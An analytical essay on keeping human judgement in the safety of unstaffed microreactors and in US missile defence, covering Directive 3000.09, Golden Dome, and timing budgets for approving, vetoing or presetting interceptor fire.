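There is a good case for designing reactors that don't need operators to keep them safe. At Three Mile Island, operators cut back cooling that the core needed. If a reactor shuts itself down and loses heat through natural convection, a crew's mistake or absence is less likely to cause an accident. People are also poor at watching for events that almost never happen, as Hawley found with Patriot crews. If analysis and tests show that a microreactor stays within the dose limit without operators' help, a full control room crew may add cost but little safety.

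That argument rests on passive safety and a simple protection system. It does not justify giving the safety function to a learned controller, which would replace one fallible decision-maker with another that has a much shorter record. An owner could reasonably use such a controller to follow load if the reactor stayed safe whatever the controller commanded. The owner would have to demonstrate this for the worst possible sequence of drum movements, including uneven ones.

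One argument against removing operators is that the safety analysis may be wrong. Crews in simulated emergencies sometimes handled conditions that their procedures did not cover, and a reactor with nobody on site loses that ability. An error in a standard design could affect every reactor built to it. The risk would also be greater if regulators allowed fewer operators, fewer inspectors and sites closer to people all at once, because each change removes a way to notice a mistake or limit its effects. Remote control adds a communication link that can fail or give an attacker a way in.

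One person in charge of many reactors could also face several emergencies at once. If ten reactors each needed attention 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two or more would need it at once for about 37 hours a year, which a backup operator could handle. But if a storm or a faulty software update affected all ten together, the operator would have ten emergencies. The survey respondents expected people to do the most in abnormal conditions, but a remote operator who rarely intervenes would have little practice at handling them.

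Owners could keep staff at the first reactors and record every time the staff's actions mattered for safety. About half of the survey respondents already expected to change how they operate as they deployed more reactors. But the record would take a long time to become convincing. Even if operators never had to prevent an accident in 100 reactor-years, the true rate of accidents they would need to prevent could still plausibly be as high as three in every 100 reactor-years, or three a year in a fleet of 100.

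## Human judgement in missile defence, 2012 to 2026

Engineers may be able to design a microreactor that stays safe whatever its operators do, but they cannot design such an interceptor, because one that works properly still does harm if it hits the wrong target. Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has set its conditions for weapons that choose their own targets in one policy document, Directive 3000.09.

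### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase kept from the version it revised, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). A commander might exercise this judgement by deciding when, where and against what kind of target to switch on an automatic mode. The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot.

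The Arms Control Association noted that the revision again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities. Some vagueness is useful because one policy has to cover both an operator with an hour to decide and a ship's crew with seconds. But the vagueness also makes it hard to show that any particular weapon violates the policy.

The directive's definitions are more exact:

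- A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Software may still find, track and rank the targets and time the shot.
- An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

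Patriot's semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, fits the first definition, and its automatic mode, with a human on the loop, fits the third. The boundary depends on what counts as a specific group of targets. One flight of enemy aircraft counts, but a type of aircraft does not. An officer who approves fire on the ten missiles now on the screen has therefore selected the targets, but if the officer approves fire on any ballistic missile that appears in the next hour, the weapon selects them.

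Developers must test all these weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or request an operator's input. Its controls must show which actions the system will take and which the operator must perform. This rule addresses the confusion of 2003, when an order to bring Patriot launchers to ready caused one to fire. Once a weapon is in service, its owners must retest it when the software changes and watch for new conditions that require more tests.

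The directive requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. It does not define how much confidence is sufficient, or how testers could reach it for an attack that nobody has seen, a problem Parnas raised in 1985.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. In both reviews, the officials check the provisions for human judgement, the tests and the legal position. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

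### The exemption for sudden and mass attacks

Many missile defences do not need the senior reviews. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" (attacks too fast or too large for the usual procedure). The targets must be *materiel* (equipment, not people). The weapons must still meet the ordinary rules for buying weapons and the directive's requirements for testing and human judgement.

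The exemption depends on how the armed forces intend to use the weapon. A battery meant to intercept missiles can qualify even if its software might mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile, as Patriot's did in 2003. The senior reviewers would then not see the weapon, so the ordinary tests would have to find that fault.

It is unclear whether the exemption would cover a national shield. The exemption includes "networked defense", in which the weapon is away from the place it protects, so an interceptor in orbit that guards a military base might qualify. But it is for "local defense" of installations, and defending a whole country is hard to describe that way. On a narrow reading, interceptors that fire without approval for each target would need either a waiver or both senior reviews.

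### The changes ordered in 2026

A Department of Defense official described the 2023 revision as "a clarification, not a major change". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) may lead to a larger change. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. Public reports do not make clear whether the department met it. If it did, the 2023 definitions and exemptions may have changed.

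The memorandum gives little guidance on what the update should contain. It requires artificial intelligence in national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system whose operator can only stop an engagement would meet that definition. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for updating the definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

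The armed forces had already revised their guidance on choosing targets. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, a new chapter approved in April 2026 describes a possible move from humans in the loop to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". It covers targeting in general and gives no rules for missile defence.

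### What Golden Dome has announced, bought and tested

Research on battle management software continued after the Strategic Defense Initiative. In 2014, DARPA began Distributed Battle Management, a research programme to help pilots and airborne commanders coordinate when an enemy jams their communications. It was about air combat more than missile defence.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Donald Trump ordered in January 2025, is much more ambitious than the present homeland defence, which is meant only for an attack by a country such as North Korea or Iran. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* quotes Golden Dome's aim of defending the country against "any foreign aerial attack".

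The first stage will be less ambitious than the order. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said it would protect against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack" by 2028 and that the full shield would follow by 2035, according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. Guetlein has not disclosed the 2028 design, but Defense Daily suggests that it could consist largely of the existing ground-based interceptors in Alaska, plus some Patriot and other batteries.

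MeriTalk's *First Golden Dome Site Is Operational* reports that the Golden Dome programme has awarded contracts for space-based interceptors, command and control, radars and some munitions. The Space Force has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, to develop the interceptors. It plans to demonstrate an initial capability in 2028, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*.

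Guetlein said in September 2026 that the programme had successfully tested its command and control twice, in December 2025 and summer 2026. MeriTalk reports no details of the tests, such as how many missiles were involved or what the operators did. Guetlein also said the first site was operational but did not describe its functions. Command and control therefore counts as a prototype, and the space-based interceptors are still in development.

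The software is supposed to change how air defence units work together. Today a unit normally comes with its own sensor, interceptors and command post. In Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026), Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the Army's space and missile defence forces, describes an arrangement in which commanders could instead combine "any sensor, best shooter, right C2" (command and control).

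Five separate packages, each with its own sensor, launcher and command post, offer five ways to engage a missile. If every sensor could work with every launcher and every command post, there would be 125. The extra choices could let a distant launcher hit a missile that the nearest one would miss. They could also help with a problem from 2003, when Patriot crews had too little information from other units. However, an officer might then have to approve a shot based on another unit's sensor without knowing that sensor's faults. One bad track could also mislead every unit on the network.

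### What commanders have said about authority

Guetlein has given the clearest public answer on who would authorise an interception. He said that a person can be in the loop for every decision in peacetime, but that the system can become steadily more automated as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support the programme and describe the view from inside the defence industry, quote these remarks in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (2026). They object that Guetlein did not say who would control the level of automation. Somebody has to decide that the threat has accelerated, and which shots the system may then take by itself.

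Major General Mark Piper, deputy director of operations at the North American air defence command NORAD, wants an automated network that can respond in milliseconds, according to La Nación. A Pentagon official, replying to Bloomberg about the new targeting guidance, said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its artificial intelligence does not select or strike targets by itself. Patriot's automatic mode fires without approval, so both claims can be true only if the department excludes that mode, perhaps because it does not count the mode's rules as artificial intelligence or its shots as critical decisions.

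The task force preparing to operate Golden Dome has held planning sessions with about 300 people since February 2026 to work out how the shield would work. "There's a lot we still have to figure out", its deputy commander told reporters in October, according to Military Times.

### A time budget for one engagement

How much authority a person can keep depends on how long the person has. The time for a decision is whatever remains after the sensors have found and tracked the missile and the interceptor has had time to reach it:

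$$t_{\text{decision}} = t_{\text{latest interception}} - t_{\text{tracking}} - t_{\text{flight}}$$

Part of the budget comes from published figures. Both sides in the dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative worked from a burn time of four or five minutes for long-range missiles, followed by 20 to 30 minutes of coasting. GAO gives the speed of a Scud as about 1.7 kilometres a second. Golden Dome's own figures are secret, so the other figures below are assumed round numbers.

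In the first case, an interceptor in orbit has to hit a long-range missile before its engines stop, four minutes after launch. Tracking takes one minute. The interceptor is 600 kilometres away and averages 5 kilometres a second. In the second case, an interceptor on the ground has to hit a warhead before it finishes coasting, 24 minutes after launch, and takes ten minutes to reach it. In the third case, a battery first detects a Scud at 100 kilometres, a minute before impact, and has to destroy it at least 15 kilometres away.

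| | Interceptor in orbit | Interceptor on the ground, long-range missile | Battery, short-range missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest interception | 240 seconds | 24 minutes | 51 seconds |
| Detection and tracking | 60 seconds | 8 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Interceptor's flight | 120 seconds | 10 minutes | 15 seconds |
| **Left to approve the shot** | **60 seconds** | **6 minutes** | **26 seconds** |
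| Left to stop the shot | 180 seconds | 16 minutes | 41 seconds |

(The clock starts at the missile's launch in the first two columns and at first detection in the third.)

The last row gives a longer time for review because it includes the interceptor's flight. A person must approve a shot before launch, but can veto it until just before impact if the interceptor can receive an order to abort.

The orbital case depends most on the assumptions. If the missile burned for only three minutes, a shot over 600 kilometres would leave no time for approval. The minute in the table also has to cover sending the data to the officer and the order back to the satellite.

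Each second spent deciding also shortens an interceptor's reach, in this example by 5 kilometres. If the software fires as soon as it has a track, the interceptor has three minutes to fly and can reach a missile 900 kilometres away. If a person takes a minute to approve, the reach falls to 600 kilometres and the area covered falls by more than half. Of 1,000 interceptors spread evenly around the Earth, about five would be in range of a given launch in the first case and about two in the second. To keep the same number in range while allowing a minute for approval, the United States would need 2.25 times as many interceptors.

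Responding in milliseconds would add little. If the software cut its decision time from one second to one millisecond, the interceptor would gain 5 kilometres of reach. Nearly all the benefit of automation comes from removing the minute a human takes to decide, so a system that took several seconds to check a track against another sensor would keep most of that benefit.

### Approval of every shot

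The Pentagon has publicly supported requiring a person to approve each engagement. Hawley reached a similar view after studying Patriot crews, and recommended that soldiers make the final decision to fire.

The time budget supports this position for small attacks by long-range missiles, as long as the interceptors are on the ground. Deciding on ten warheads at half a minute each takes five minutes, and six are available. If the shield of 2028 is mainly the existing ground-based system, and the attack comes from a country with few missiles, there will be enough time for human approval.

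But a crew that deliberates may lose the chance to fire again if the first interceptor misses. Suppose the crew needs a minute to see whether the first interceptor has hit, and a second would need five minutes to reach the target. The first interception must then happen by minute 18, so the first interceptor has to leave at minute 8, as soon as the track is ready. A crew that takes longer can still fire two interceptors together, but this wastes one whenever the first would have hit.

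The 26 seconds available against the short-range missile are enough for one decision, perhaps two. If four missiles arrive together and each approval takes ten seconds, there is no time to approve shots at the last two. A mass attack rules out individual approval of shots from orbit. Gopalaswamy and Dant expect hundreds of launches in a large attack. With 200 launches at once and 15 seconds for each approval, 50 officers would have to work in parallel to finish within the minute. Their decisions would also affect one another, because an interceptor that one officer uses is no longer available to the rest.

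An officer could instead approve fire on all 200 missiles with one decision. Under the directive, this would probably still count as selecting a specific group of targets, so the weapon would remain semi-autonomous. The officer would judge whether an attack was under way but could not check whether each of the 200 tracks was a missile.

Approval also does no good if nobody knows who can give it. In December 2023, drones flew over a joint military base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, the base detected them but could not tell what they intended, and no one had the authority to act. The *Vincennes* case showed that clear authority is not enough either.

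### Supervision with a veto

The second position lets the system fire while a person watches and can stop it. The directive's exemption and the new targeting guidance both allow for this arrangement. Supporters can argue that it gives a person more time to review a shot than requiring approval does, since the table shows three minutes instead of one for the orbital case.

The extra time helps only if the supervisor gets new information during the flight, for example from a second satellite, and an abort order can reach the interceptor. An aborted interceptor in orbit is also lost for the rest of the battle. Against the Scud, the veto adds only 15 seconds.

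In a mass attack, a supervisor with three minutes to review 200 shots has less than one second for each. The only practical veto would be an order to stop the whole engagement. If five of the 200 tracks looked doubtful, the supervisor would have to let the system fire at all five or let the other 195 missiles through. Designers could reduce this problem by having the software hold fire on the doubtful tracks and present only those to the supervisor, who would then have about half a minute for each. This works only if the software marks the right tracks as doubtful. It would not hold back a track that it had misclassified with high confidence, as Patriot did with the British Tornado.

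### Automatic fire within preset limits

Gopalaswamy and Dant argue that a large attack will leave no time for a person to decide on each shot from orbit. They want "rules written in advance for a machine in orbit" and crews who practise with those rules long before they need them. Commanders would use their judgement when writing the rules and deciding when to activate them.

The short time available to intercept missiles in their boost phase during a mass attack supports setting firing rules in advance. A rule might allow the system to fire only during an alert that a commander has declared, only at objects rising from listed areas, and only if two kinds of sensor agree. The commander could spend hours on such rules and test them in simulation.

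Commanders limit how often the rules can cause a mistake by choosing when to activate them. Suppose 300 harmless rockets are launched around the world each year, and the rules misclassify one in 1,000 of them as an attack. A system that was always active would fire at a harmless rocket about once every three years. A system activated for only ten days a year would do so about once every 120 years. But those ten days would fall in a crisis, when shooting down another country's rocket could do the most damage.

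An enemy could also study the rules. It might launch cheap rockets to make the system waste its interceptors, or disguise an attack so that it met none of the conditions. Gopalaswamy and Dant likewise ask what happens if an adversary has learned what moves the slider. Keeping the rules secret makes this harder, but it also prevents outsiders from looking for mistakes in them.

They cite Israel's civil defence command as a model. It can issue warnings within seconds of a radar detection, with no person in the chain, using rules it wrote beforehand and rehearsed against thousands of real launches. This is good evidence that preset rules can be fast, but weaker evidence that they are safe for interceptions, because a false warning sends people to a shelter unnecessarily, while a false interception may destroy an aircraft or a satellite. A shield in space also won't have thousands of real attacks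 to practise on.

The three arrangements can be combined. One system could require approval to fire at a single missile, fire under supervision at a small group of missiles, and use preset rules only in a mass attack. Guetlein's remarks suggest something similar. Choosing when to switch modes then becomes the most important human decision, and designers have to make the current mode obvious to avoid a repeat of the F/A-18 shooting.

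### What auditors have found

The Pentagon's guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI) may not reach the people who build its systems. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials, each involved with one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after it entered service, and six had identified risks in using their system in operations.

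The ten projects include tools for surveillance and tactical decisions as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage. The survey is too small to give a rate for the whole department. GAO's findings are not specific to missile defence, but they cast doubt on whether the directive's monitoring requirement will be met by default. The office that teaches the principles had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

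Golden Dome is harder to audit because Guetlein keeps its design from the public to avoid helping an adversary. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses costs for Congress, estimated that a shield meeting the original order would cost $1.2 trillion, compared with the programme's own figure of $185 billion. The programme first briefed the office's analysts on 25 September 2026, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported. Guetlein had already replied that the estimate did not reflect what he was building.

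The secrecy also leaves a disagreement about the software unresolved. Gopalaswamy and Dant found no published award that covers the rules connecting sensors to interceptors, or a test of those rules. Guetlein says that command and control is under contract and has passed two tests. Both accounts could be correct if the tests checked whether the units can exchange data and orders, but not which targets the software would choose.
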